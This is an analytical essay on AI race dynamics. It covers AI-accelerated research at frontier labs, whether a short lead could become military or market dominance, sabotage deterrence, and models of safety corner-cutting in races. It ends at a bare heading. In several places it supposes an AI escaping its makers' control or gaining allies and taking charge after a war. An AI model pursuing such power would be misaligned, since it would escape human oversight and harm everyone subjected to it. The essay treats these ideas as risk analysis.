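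By autumn 2026, there was direct evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported in September that Claude led an estimated 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development in August. This is suggestive but hard to interpret, because Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and AI could lead a quarter of the work without speeding it up by a quarter. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the measure as a way for the public to track how much AI contributes to building its successors. Claude also seems to be getting better at deciding what to do next. According to The Next Web, it matched the human researcher's judgement at difficult points in real research sessions 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in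 April 2026.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data to measure how much progress had accelerated. They estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate varied from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. The evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may not have accelerated as much.

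Anthropic's public statement was more cautious. In an August report, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

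If Anthropic alone had doubled its pace for a year, it would have gained a year on its rivals. Instead, it went from slightly behind OpenAI to roughly level with it. OpenAI has therefore probably accelerated by a similar amount, as we would expect if useful methods spread quickly or if both companies found them independently. Either company could still pull ahead if its unreleased models became much better at research than anything its rivals had.

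### From better software to physical power

Software might improve within months, but building chips, robots and weapons takes longer. 80,000 Hours describes one view in which AI improves its own algorithms over three to 12 months, and another in which AI-driven growth in chips and robots transforms the world over five to 20 years. Without robots, extra intelligence eventually stops being useful, perhaps once everybody has the equivalent of 100 PhDs checking every small decision.

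A three-month lead gives a much smaller advantage in anything that grows slowly. The next table uses growth rates that 80,000 Hours reports. The last row comes from an economic model by Epoch AI in which a general-purpose robot costs less than $10,000.

| What is growing | Assumed growth | Leader's advantage after a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems that the same chips can run | 27 times a year | 2.3 times |
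| Production of AI chips | 2 times a year | 1.2 times |
| Economic output with cheap robot workers | 30 per cent a year | 1.07 times |

Even during extraordinary economic growth, a three-month lead would bring only about 7 per cent more output. Existing factories would matter much more. Car factories make about 90 million cars a year, and 80,000 Hours suggests that, if converted, they might produce between 100 million and a billion robots a year. A country with twice as many factories could be several months behind in AI and still build more robots.

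An attack that works entirely through computers avoids most of these delays. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) mentions a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. Operators of power grids and water systems sometimes take years to fix known software flaws because they can't easily switch the systems off. A developer whose AI found flaws in these systems a few months before anyone else's might be able to do enormous damage without new factories, though governing the country afterwards would be harder.

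Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, doubts that much greater power is enough for domination. Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but failed to get the political outcome it wanted in any of them. On North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, a small group with Stone Age technology has violently resisted all attempts at contact.

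These examples mostly show that strong countries limit what they will do to win. Industrialised countries have very little to gain from North Sentinel, and could easily take it by force if they didn't care about the inhabitants. Mateusz's standard for a decisive advantage includes winning in a morally acceptable way, so the examples are relevant to a democracy that wants to spread its values. They are less reassuring about a government or an AI without such scruples.

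Readers in Grace's group discussed a possible counterexample from the 16th century, when a few hundred Spaniards brought down the Aztec empire and another small force did the same to the Inca empire. Some readers replied that the Spaniards carried diseases the local people had no immunity to, and that large numbers of local allies joined them. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find allies too, for instance by advising one side in a world war and ending up in charge afterward. If he is right, a leader might not need to build its own army, and the slow growth of physical industry would protect its rivals less.

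### Nuclear weapons

Neither of those empires had nuclear weapons, which can protect a state even if its AI is far worse than its attacker's. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn deterrence and leave rivals at the leader's mercy. Only a strategic monopoly would clearly give a state a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power.

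Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several ways AI might create such a monopoly. It could locate nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers on land, or help design a missile defence that works. But the attacker would have to stop nearly every weapon. If a country has 300 warheads and the attacker destroys 95 per cent of them before launch, 15 are left. They also note that the United States spent heavily on missile defence during the Cold War without making nuclear missiles obsolete.

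An AI might design a new sensor or interceptor in a week, but the leading country would still have to build it, test it and install enough of them, which would probably take longer than a three-month lead would last. The danger would be greater if AI could find submarines and launchers using data that satellites and other existing sensors already collect. Even then, the leading country couldn't test its method against a full retaliation, so it would risk losing its own cities if the AI was wrong.

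Nuclear weapons therefore seem to protect a country against a rival with a short lead in AI better than being a close second does. But they protect only the countries that have them, and perhaps their allies. They also do little against a company or an AI that gains power inside a nuclear state, because a government can't use nuclear weapons on its own capital.

### Coalitions and governments

Weaker rivals could try to compensate by working together. Christiano expects coalitions to share technology until there are at most a handful of competing factions. If the leader gets most of its new ideas from public research, rivals could also slow it down by sharing their discoveries only among themselves. But a leak from any one member would be enough to let the leader learn of a discovery. Members might also be unwilling to share their best ideas with companies or countries they normally compete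 with.

Kokotajlo adds that a successful coalition is just another project, which could itself gain a decisive advantage. This is less worrying if the coalition includes most of the world, since its members would share the power. He acknowledges that it seems odd to say the world economy dominates the world. A coalition of three governments would be more worrying for everyone outside it.

Governments can also restrain a company directly. According to Grace's summary of Bostrom's chapter, states may want to monitor AI projects or take control of them if they expect an intelligence explosion. Very large projects might be easy to monitor, but small ones designed to be secret from the start would be hard to find. Frontier developers are easy to find today because they employ thousands of people and use enormous data centres. The US government showed in 2026 that it could make Anthropic withdraw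 a model. But officials might not realise what a company's unreleased models could do, and Bostrom warns that firms and academics may try to stop people seeing their research as dangerous.

Government control may keep a company from dominating the world, but it gives the lead to a state that already has an army and possibly nuclear weapons. Even Christiano thinks one side could plausibly win a war easily in this case.

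A government takeover could also make the lead longer. Anthropic and OpenAI are close rivals, but both are American. If the US government took over both, its nearest competitor would be Chinese and perhaps six months behind. If AI made three years of progress in one, a 27-fold gain, six months would put the Americans ahead by a factor of more than five (27^(1/2) ≈ 5.2), compared with 2.3 for a three-month lead. So the small gap between the two best companies is weak evidence about whether a country could dominate.

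### The threat of sabotage

A rival that can't catch up could try to slow the leader down. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states won't wait for a competitor to finish a superintelligence that might be used against them or escape its makers' control. They expect states to threaten to disable such a project, and to carry out the threat if necessary. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

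A state could begin by spying on the developer's staff. It could then secretly tamper with data or code so that training produces a disappointing model, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium enrichment. If this failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think cyberattacks would probably be enough.

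Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this form of deterrence already exists, because large AI projects are hard to protect. Data centres above ground can't withstand hypersonic missiles. Building them underground could take three to five times as long as normal construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in. To keep deterrence stable, they want states to make clear which actions would provoke which response, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals inspect them. Otherwise a state might attack a data centre that only runs an ordinary chatbot.

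The argument that sabotage could prevent domination is strongest when leads are short. A saboteur could cancel a three-month lead by delaying the leader's project for three months, without destroying it. The saboteur wouldn't need good AI of its own if it had capable spies or missiles, so even a country with no chance of coming second could prevent domination.

However, the saboteur has to know when to act. Eth and Davidson's software explosion would need no new chips or buildings, so satellites might show nothing unusual. Forethought says that tracking it would require continuously monitoring companies' research and testing their best internal models. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR couldn't establish precisely how much the company's progress had accelerated, and wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or near 3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at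 Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. A foreign intelligence service might steal better evidence but could easily misread it, and if it waited until it was certain, the leader might already have finished.

History also gives some reason to doubt that states would carry out the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it didn't attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. It hadn't attacked the Soviet programme during its own nuclear monopoly either. Attacking the data centres of a country that already has nuclear weapons would be much more dangerous than attacking China would have been then. Secret cyberattacks carry less risk, but the victim could repair the damage and improve its security.

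The threat could also cause the war it is supposed to prevent. Mateusz warns that a country that believes its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to strike first, even if it thinks it will probably win the race itself. This is so even if the belief is wrong. If superior AI turned out not to be decisive, both sides might have armed themselves and risked war over an advantage neither could have gained. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that clear warnings and inspections would prevent this, and they don't expect the standoff to last for decades.

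Sabotage by foreign states also does nothing to stop one company from pulling ahead of another in the same country. OpenAI can't threaten to bomb Anthropic's data centres, and a foreign government that feared American AI would have little reason to care which of the two was ahead. If one did pull ahead, their own government would be the main check on it.

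## Whether the first developer takes the market

Even a developer that never gains a decisive strategic advantage could capture most of the income from AI. In a *winner-take-all* market, one seller gets nearly all the revenue, even if its product is only slightly better than the next one. In a *winner-take-more* market, the leader's share is out of proportion to its edge in quality, but its rivals earn enough to stay in business. An example would be three almost equally good developers splitting the revenue 60, 30 and 10 per cent.

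A company could monopolise AI models and still be unable to dominate states. At the end of October 2026, Anthropic had annualised revenue of about $81 billion, less than 0.1 per cent of the world economy (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). Governments can tax, regulate or break up a company of that size. But Korinek and Vipra point out in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that if AI could do any cognitive task humans can, the market for AI models would be the entire economy. Whoever controlled that market would have unprecedented power, and the difference between a monopoly and a decisive strategic advantage would matter much less.

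Inventing something first is also different from profiting most from it. Researchers at Google developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But the rapid rise of these models caught Google by surprise, and OpenAI became the early market leader.

### What could concentrate the market

A frontier model is expensive to train but cheap to run for one more customer. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the computing power to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023, and that such spending on frontier models had been roughly tripling each year. The same model can edit text, write software and answer medical questions, so a developer can spread its costs across many customers in different industries.

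Suppose each frontier developer spends $10 billion a year on training, and customers together pay $30 billion a year more than it costs to run the models. The market can support three developers. If training costs triple every year while that surplus only doubles, the market can support two developers after one year and only one after two. If both triple, it can still support three.

Korinek and Vipra thought it was unclear whether costs or revenue would grow faster. Revenue has since grown very quickly. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) puts Anthropic's annual revenue rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025, so it grew ninefold in ten months. This helps explain why several developers can still afford to compete at the frontier. But some smaller ones have already given up. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI,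 a start-up, and paid $650 million for a licence to its technology. Korinek and Vipra think rising training costs played an important role in this deal and two similar ones.

A second mechanism is user data. More customers give a developer more examples to learn from, which improves its AI and attracts more customers. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) presents an economic model in which this loop pushes the industry towards a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several, if usage improves the AI enough relative to how quickly old data lose their value. The paper argues that the industry is moving in this direction as developers rely less on public text and more on human feedback and AI-generated data.

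There are good reasons to doubt that this loop is strong enough. Korinek and Vipra say that user data are not the main source of improvement. They also describe work by the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind if each additional piece of data improves the model much less than the one before. Synthetic data may help followers too, since a developer with few users but many chips can generate plenty. If user data were decisive, OpenAI should have pulled away from Anthropic, which had far fewer users for years.

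Third, a developer that earns more can reinvest more in computing power. Anthropic has committed to spending $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing, and EconoTimes reports that about half of this falls due by the end of 2030. However, developers can also buy chips with investors' money, so a runner-up with less revenue can keep competing as long as investors believe it might win.

Finally, a developer with better AI may do faster research. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the company's stock market filing, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. But its rivals are trying the same thing, and OpenAI seems to have sped up about as much as Anthropic has. This would concentrate the market only if one developer's research sped up well before everyone else's.

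### What keeps rivals in business

Most customers can switch AI models more easily than they could leave a social network. People stay on a social network because their friends are there, but a ChatGPT user gains little from other people joining. A business can often send its requests to a different developer's model after fairly small changes to its software.

When products are this similar, sellers tend to undercut each other until prices are barely above the cost of serving a customer. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to it in 2024. OpenAI had cut its price for a given amount of output by 92 per cent in less than 20 months, and competition had pushed the price of Meta's Llama models to zero.

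Open-weight models limit what a leader can charge even if most customers never use them. If a free model can summarise a document well enough, customers won't pay much more for a better summary. The leader can still charge a lot for tasks that only its model can do, but imitation is cheap, so other models can usually do them several months later.

Fierce competition can also end in concentration. Many digital platforms went through years of heavy losses before most competitors gave up and the survivors began to earn monopoly profits. Korinek and Vipra warn that the same could happen in AI. Low prices are therefore weak evidence that the market will stay competitive, since they may be driving rivals out.

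Antitrust law could prevent some of this. Authorities could block mergers, or require developers to share data or adopt common technical standards that make switching easier. They could also make leading developers disclose research results, which would weaken the advantage of having better AI for research. In July 2024, the American, British and EU competition authorities issued a rare joint statement about the risks of concentration in AI. But deals like Microsoft's with Inflection can achieve much of what a merger would without being one. Antitrust cases also often take years, much longer than the months a lead lasts in this market.

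Chip supply was the most concentrated part of the industry in 2024. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors. Much of the profit from AI could therefore go to a chip supplier, whichever developer has the best model.

### How a national lead could compound

Some of the same mechanisms could operate between countries. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two competing economies to find when an early lead in AI grows by itself. A *decisive economic advantage* is an income gap that keeps widening and that the follower can't act in time to close. It doesn't imply that the leader can win a war.

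Sytsma tracks gaps in how good the two economies' AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. The leader gets a head start lasting three to 24 months, during which outside advantages widen all three gaps. That range is how long the head start lasts, not how far ahead the leader is. Afterwards, the outcome depends on whether the gaps reinforce each other faster than they close.

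If hardware is plentiful, the main dynamics involve only two gaps, measured as logarithms. Let x be the gap in quality and z the gap in use. In slightly simplified notation,

rate of change of x = βz − ax

rate of change of z = ρx − bz

Here a and b are the rates at which the gaps close by themselves, as the follower imitates the leader and the leader runs out of new uses for AI. β measures how strongly wider use improves quality, and ρ measures how strongly better quality increases use. If a and b are positive, the lead shrinks when βρ is less than ab and grows when βρ is greater.

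For example, let a and b both be 0.2 a year, and let the leader start 10 per cent ahead in both quality and use. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the gaps halve about every seven years. If β and ρ are both 0.9, the leader is 21 per cent ahead after one year and more than 100 per cent ahead after three.

Sytsma calls this loop between use and quality a flywheel. Another route is an intelligence explosion, in which a is negative and the quality gap grows even without wider use. The last route is through hardware, where the leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres, uses more AI, learns from using it, and earns still more. A chip shortage can therefore hold the leader back at first but protect it later, if the leader can afford new capacity and the follower can't.

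Fast imitation could stop the lead from compounding, as could a hardware shortage that extra income doesn't relieve. If hardware is plentiful, slow investment only delays the divergence.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with different assumptions. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39 to 62 per cent of them, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. A gap that large requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. In about a fifth of the simulations, the two economies were converging instead.

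The high percentages mostly result from the assumptions. Sytsma drew the rate at which the quality gap changes by itself uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so AI sped up its own improvement in about 2,500 of the simulations. The leader reached the 100-fold gap in 1,942 of these (about 78 per cent), but in only 82 of the other 1,500 or so (about 5 per cent). The model therefore gives little reason to expect such dominance without something like an intelligence explosion.

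Even the intelligence explosion cases may not apply to close rivals. Sytsma based the top of the range on a situation where only the leader has automated AI research, but a follower a few months behind would probably automate its own research soon after. Sytsma also assumes that catching up doesn't get easier as the follower falls further behind and has more to copy, and acknowledges that if it did get easier, the gap might become very large but would eventually stop growing.

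The length of the head start mattered less than one might expect. The 100-fold gap appeared in about 60 per cent of the simulations with a 24-month head start and 42 per cent of those with a three-month one. If the feedback is strong enough, even a small initial gap can grow, so a short lead is less reassuring.

Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower acts once the leader's income is five times its own. Strong measures to slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware prevented the 100-fold gap in 93 per cent of cases without an intelligence explosion, but only 12 per cent of cases with one. Acting earlier worked better. A real follower might not be able to take these measures, since it would need some control over the leader's chip supply.

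DeepSeek-R1 followed OpenAI's first reasoning models within five months, despite American export controls on chips, which seems to be evidence that leads in AI don't compound. A summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage* replies that two countries can have equally good models and still differ greatly in how widely they use AI, how many data centres they have and how much they earn. If so, R1 may only have blocked one route to dominance for a while.

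The distinction is correct, but R1 is more reassuring than this suggests. It is evidence that a quality gap can close quickly, which corresponds to a high a in the equations. The higher a is, the stronger the other feedback, including the feedback through hardware, has to be for a lead to grow. The summary also notes that China is good at building infrastructure and deploying technology at scale. A country that is behind in AI models could therefore end up ahead economically.

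### Who is winning the market in late 2026

OpenAI's early lead is the best available test of whether being first brings lasting market share. In September 2023, when Korinek and Vipra circulated the first draft of their paper, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. At the end of 2023, OpenAI had 39 per cent of the generative AI market, Microsoft, whose products ran on OpenAI's models, had 30 per cent, and Google had 7 per cent. By November 2024, OpenAI had lost its technical lead, and 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4, but OpenAI was still well ahead in users and revenue.

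OpenAI's lead didn't last much longer among businesses. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business customers in April 2026, citing data from the payments company Ramp. Forlini's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue (income from a recent period projected over a full year) at about $50 billion at the end of November, well below Anthropic's $81 billion a month earlier.

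This comparison exaggerates Anthropic's lead, because Anthropic counts sales through partners in full. Axios explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026) that a widely reported figure of $70 billion for OpenAI had used the same method. OpenAI's revenue has hardly changed since then, so a fairer comparison is roughly $81 billion for Anthropic and $70 billion for OpenAI, which is far from winner-take-all. Anthropic's growth has also slowed. Its annualized revenue more than quintupled in the first five months of 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) put it above $65 billion at the end of July, and it rose only about a quarter from then to the end of October.

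Anthropic's and OpenAI's losses differ more than their sales. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter. In November, The Next Web put OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the quarter at $10.9 billion, while *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) gives an operating loss of $13.5 billion. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash this year, but Forlini reports that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If it can spend all of that, it could keep going at this rate for almost three years without raising more money, so its losses are unlikely to force it out of the market soon.

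OpenAI has kept its lead among ordinary users better. In its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, the company said it had 1.2 billion weekly users in September. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*. OpenAI's lead is probably larger than these figures suggest, because a monthly count includes occasional users whom a weekly count often misses. But Google is catching up quickly, and it can offer its AI to people who already use Gmail and its other products. Google's AI revenue is hard to compare with the others' because it sells much of its AI as part of these products.

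Cheaper models put pressure on all three companies. On 1 December, Amazon released an open-weight model called Ergo. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026) reports that Ergo passed 65 per cent of the tasks on Amazon's coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 per cent at ten times the cost. Suppose an attempt costs $1 with Ergo and $10 with Opus, and the customer can easily tell when an attempt has failed. Trying Ergo first and sending only its failures to Opus costs an average of $4.50 per task, compared with $10 for using Opus alone, and should solve at least as many tasks. Opus receives only $3.50 of that $4.50, so the best developer can lose more than half of its revenue from a customer when a clearly worse model is much cheaper.

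Whether Anthropic's lead among businesses will last depends largely on how hard it is for customers to switch. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that half of a lead on benchmarks disappears within six to 12 months, but argues that switching costs last longer. It puts the share of the business market for AI coding held by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, at 54 per cent, and says companies have built the tool deeply into how they test and release software. But *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the AI supply chain, cautions that a large market share doesn't by itself show market power, since a firm may just be better than its competitors.

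Recent events suggest that customers respond to quality. OpenAI's revenue stopped growing at least partly because of the disappointing reception of GPT-6.2, according to the report Forlini describes. But OpenAI says its annualised revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter, so losing first place hasn't stopped it from selling to them. Anthropic's lead in coding is too recent to show whether companies would stay if a rival's tool became clearly better. OpenAI's experience suggests that many would leave within a year or two.

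## What close rivals mean for safety and for agreements among developers

A close rival may keep the leading AI developer from dominating others, but it also leaves the leader less time for safety. Suppose the leader could finish an advanced AI system in January and the runner-up in April. The leader could spend up to three extra months testing and correcting its system and still finish first. With a two-week lead, it would have only two weeks. Any time the runner-up spends on its own precautions adds to the leader's time, so if the runner-up took two extra months, the three months would become five.

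Developers rarely know exactly how far ahead they are, which makes caution riskier. If the lead is equally likely to be anything from zero to six months, a leader that spends three months on safety work has a 50 per cent chance of losing first place. The lead may also shrink when safety matters most, if AI speeds up everyone's research. But AI could speed up safety research too, and some precautions cost little because customers want reliable products.

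### How much caution a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this trade-off mathematically. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ. It chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety), and the team with the highest value of c − s builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between the teams. A team values a rival's success as much as its own if e is 0, and considers it as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

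Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.3 ahead of the runner-up, and e is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the runner-up could win by choosing just under 0.5, which would be worth almost 0.5 to it. Letting the leader win would be worth only 0.4 (0.8 × 0.5), so the runner-up would cut its precautions and overtake. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the runner-up would have to go down to 0.3 to win, which would be worth no more to it than letting the leader win (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3). The highest safety level at which the leader still wins is therefore 0.6, which leaves a 40 per cent chance of disaster.

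If the leader's advantage is Δ, the same reasoning gives it a safety level of

s = Δ/e

or 1 if Δ is larger than e. With an advantage of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the chance of disaster in the example doubles to 80 per cent. If the two teams are exactly level and care at all who wins, disaster is certain.

The next table shows the chance of disaster, calculated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, when µ is 2. At that value, the best possible team is ahead of the worst by twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

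| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Lower enmity always reduces the chance of disaster. More teams usually increase it, partly because the top two of five random teams tend to be closer together than a random pair. But more teams can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. If µ is 6 and e is 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 2.1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

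The surprising result is that the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because each must then choose a safety level that suits the average case. A team that knows it has a close rival will cut corners, even if both are very capable. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI developers were this ignorant, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. That is much less true now that anyone can compare the leading models on public tests, although developers still can't see each other's unreleased models.

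Values of e close to 1 are probably too high for companies. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might have arrived more slowly without the two companies' intense rivalry. But executives who strongly dislike each other can still much prefer a competitor's safe AI to a catastrophe. Enmity could be higher between governments if each thinks that losing would mean permanent subjection to the other.

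### When a close race is safer

In this model, even the smallest advantage guarantees victory. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider this too extreme and let luck affect the outcome. The more a small difference in performance improves a team's chance of winning, the more *decisive* they call the race. In a standard formula of this kind, a team that performs better by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−kd)), where k measures decisiveness. If d is 0.1, the better team wins 52 per cent of the time when k is 1 and 99 per cent of the time when k is 50.

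Emery and colleagues found that decisive races are generally more dangerous, because cutting corners improves a team's chances more. They also found that when teams learn about their rivals, those that turn out to be far apart compete less, while those that turn out to be close neglect safety to get ahead. The second effect is larger only in highly decisive races. In other races, it is usually safer for teams to know where they stand.

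Taking the lead in the commercial AI race doesn't seem very decisive, since the leader has changed often and the companies that fell behind have kept most of their customers. Openness about capabilities is therefore probably safe for now, but it could become dangerous if developers came to believe that the first to reach some level of capability would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

Emery and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. This makes the race more dangerous because losers tend to be the less capable teams, which cut more corners. Also, if a team's safety depends half on its own precautions and half on its rival's, it gains only half as much from being careful, so it has a reason to rely on its rival's efforts.

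*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a longer race between two states. Their knowledge grows over time, partly by luck, and in each period a state can deploy the technology or wait to understand it better. A more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

Closeness makes this race more dangerous if enmity is moderate, or if the state that is behind has little chance of winning even by cutting corners, because the laggard then has no reason to gamble until it catches up. But if enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it will gamble while it is behind, and the risk falls once it draws level. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. A runner far behind gives up, and two who are level may not risk being caught cheating. The runner most likely to cheat is slightly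 behind and can win only by cutting a corner.

If this is right, the most dangerous position for China may be its current one, a few months behind the best American models. Export controls that hold it there could make its government more willing to take risks, while controls that put it years behind might make its government less willing. This depends on how hostile the two governments are, and the model is much too simple for us to work out from it how many months would count as "a little way behind".

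Better safety research can also increase the risk. Suppose a cautious version of the technology has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a powerful one has a 20 per cent chance, which both states consider too high. If researchers cut the powerful version's risk to 10 per cent, a state might deploy it, and the overall risk would rise from 2 to 10 per cent. Stafford and colleagues found that further improvements eventually reduce the risk.

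Both papers are preliminary drafts, and their conclusions come from simplified models. The American atomic bomb project is a real case in which fear of a rival encouraged risk-taking. The physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues showed that this was improbable, but some remained nervous until the first test. By then the rival German project posed little threat, so a rival that people merely believe to be close can encourage risk-taking much as a close one does.

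### The Intelligence Rising games

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and technology companies from both countries. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. On each turn, every team chooses two policy actions and what AI research to do, and can keep these choices secret. The most advanced technology in the game is *radically transformative AI*, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

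Several teams often reached this level on the final turn. Each then rolled dice to find out whether its system was safe, and the story ended badly if any system failed. Under this rule, each extra developer makes a bad ending more likely. If each system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending is 80 per cent with one developer but only 51 per cent with three (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

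In almost every game, the facilitator offered players the chance to delay deploying transformative AI, but no team ever delayed because of an imminent safety concern. Companies urged governments to take safety seriously while neglecting it themselves. In a few games, the teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology together. The facilitator then asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

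These results are weak evidence that real developers would finish close together. The game holds an American election every two turns, which represent four years, so a turn lasts about two years. Two teams that finish on the same turn could be almost two years apart, far longer than the gaps between today's leading developers. The facilitators also sometimes introduced a research breakthrough as an independent discovery that everyone could use, so near-simultaneous success was partly built into the rules.

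The players' recklessness is more informative, because many of them worked on AI or were training to, and many already knew about the risks. But they had nothing to lose. They may have wanted to see how the story ended, and nobody could punish them for cheating on the last turn. The three facilitators designed the game, judged the players' actions and helped write the paper. They kept written records of only 17 of the 43 games, so many of the findings depend on memory.

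Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that outcomes were often better in games where players paused before reaching the most advanced AI, which gave them time to check that it was safe. Together with the failure to delay at the end, this suggests that developers should agree on a pause well before anyone is about to win.

### One Western project or several

If rivalry makes developers careless, governments could try to reduce the number of rivals. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. Like a government takeover, a merger of all the American developers would leave a Chinese developer as the nearest rival, so the time available for safety work could rise from a few weeks to several months.

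Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives several reasons to doubt that this would work. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) China might respond by merging its own developers and speeding up, which would shrink the lead again. A government that had created the project to beat China might also find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial moment. And although one project would be easier to protect from spies than several, spies would have a stronger reason to target it.

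Rivalry also has benefits that a merger would remove. Competitors examine each other's systems for flaws, and they publish safety research to look responsible. They also make safer products if customers want them and can tell which products are safer. Forethought adds that regulation could limit the race between Western companies without a merger. This seems right, because the companies mostly answer to the same government. A merger would end the race that is easiest to regulate and leave the race between countries, which nobody can regulate without a treaty.

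Forethought's main objection is that a single project would concentrate power. The project would have no Western competitor with the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and less need to sell its best AI to others. It would also be closer to the government, which would make a coup easier. The model of Armstrong and colleagues covers only the chance of an accident, not what a winner that avoids one might do with its power.

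A government could give the merged project checks and balances, or let many companies sell access to its models. But it could abolish these arrangements later, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling good products to survive. Forethought tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, and says that anyone very confident it would be good is making a mistake.

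### One powerful AI or many

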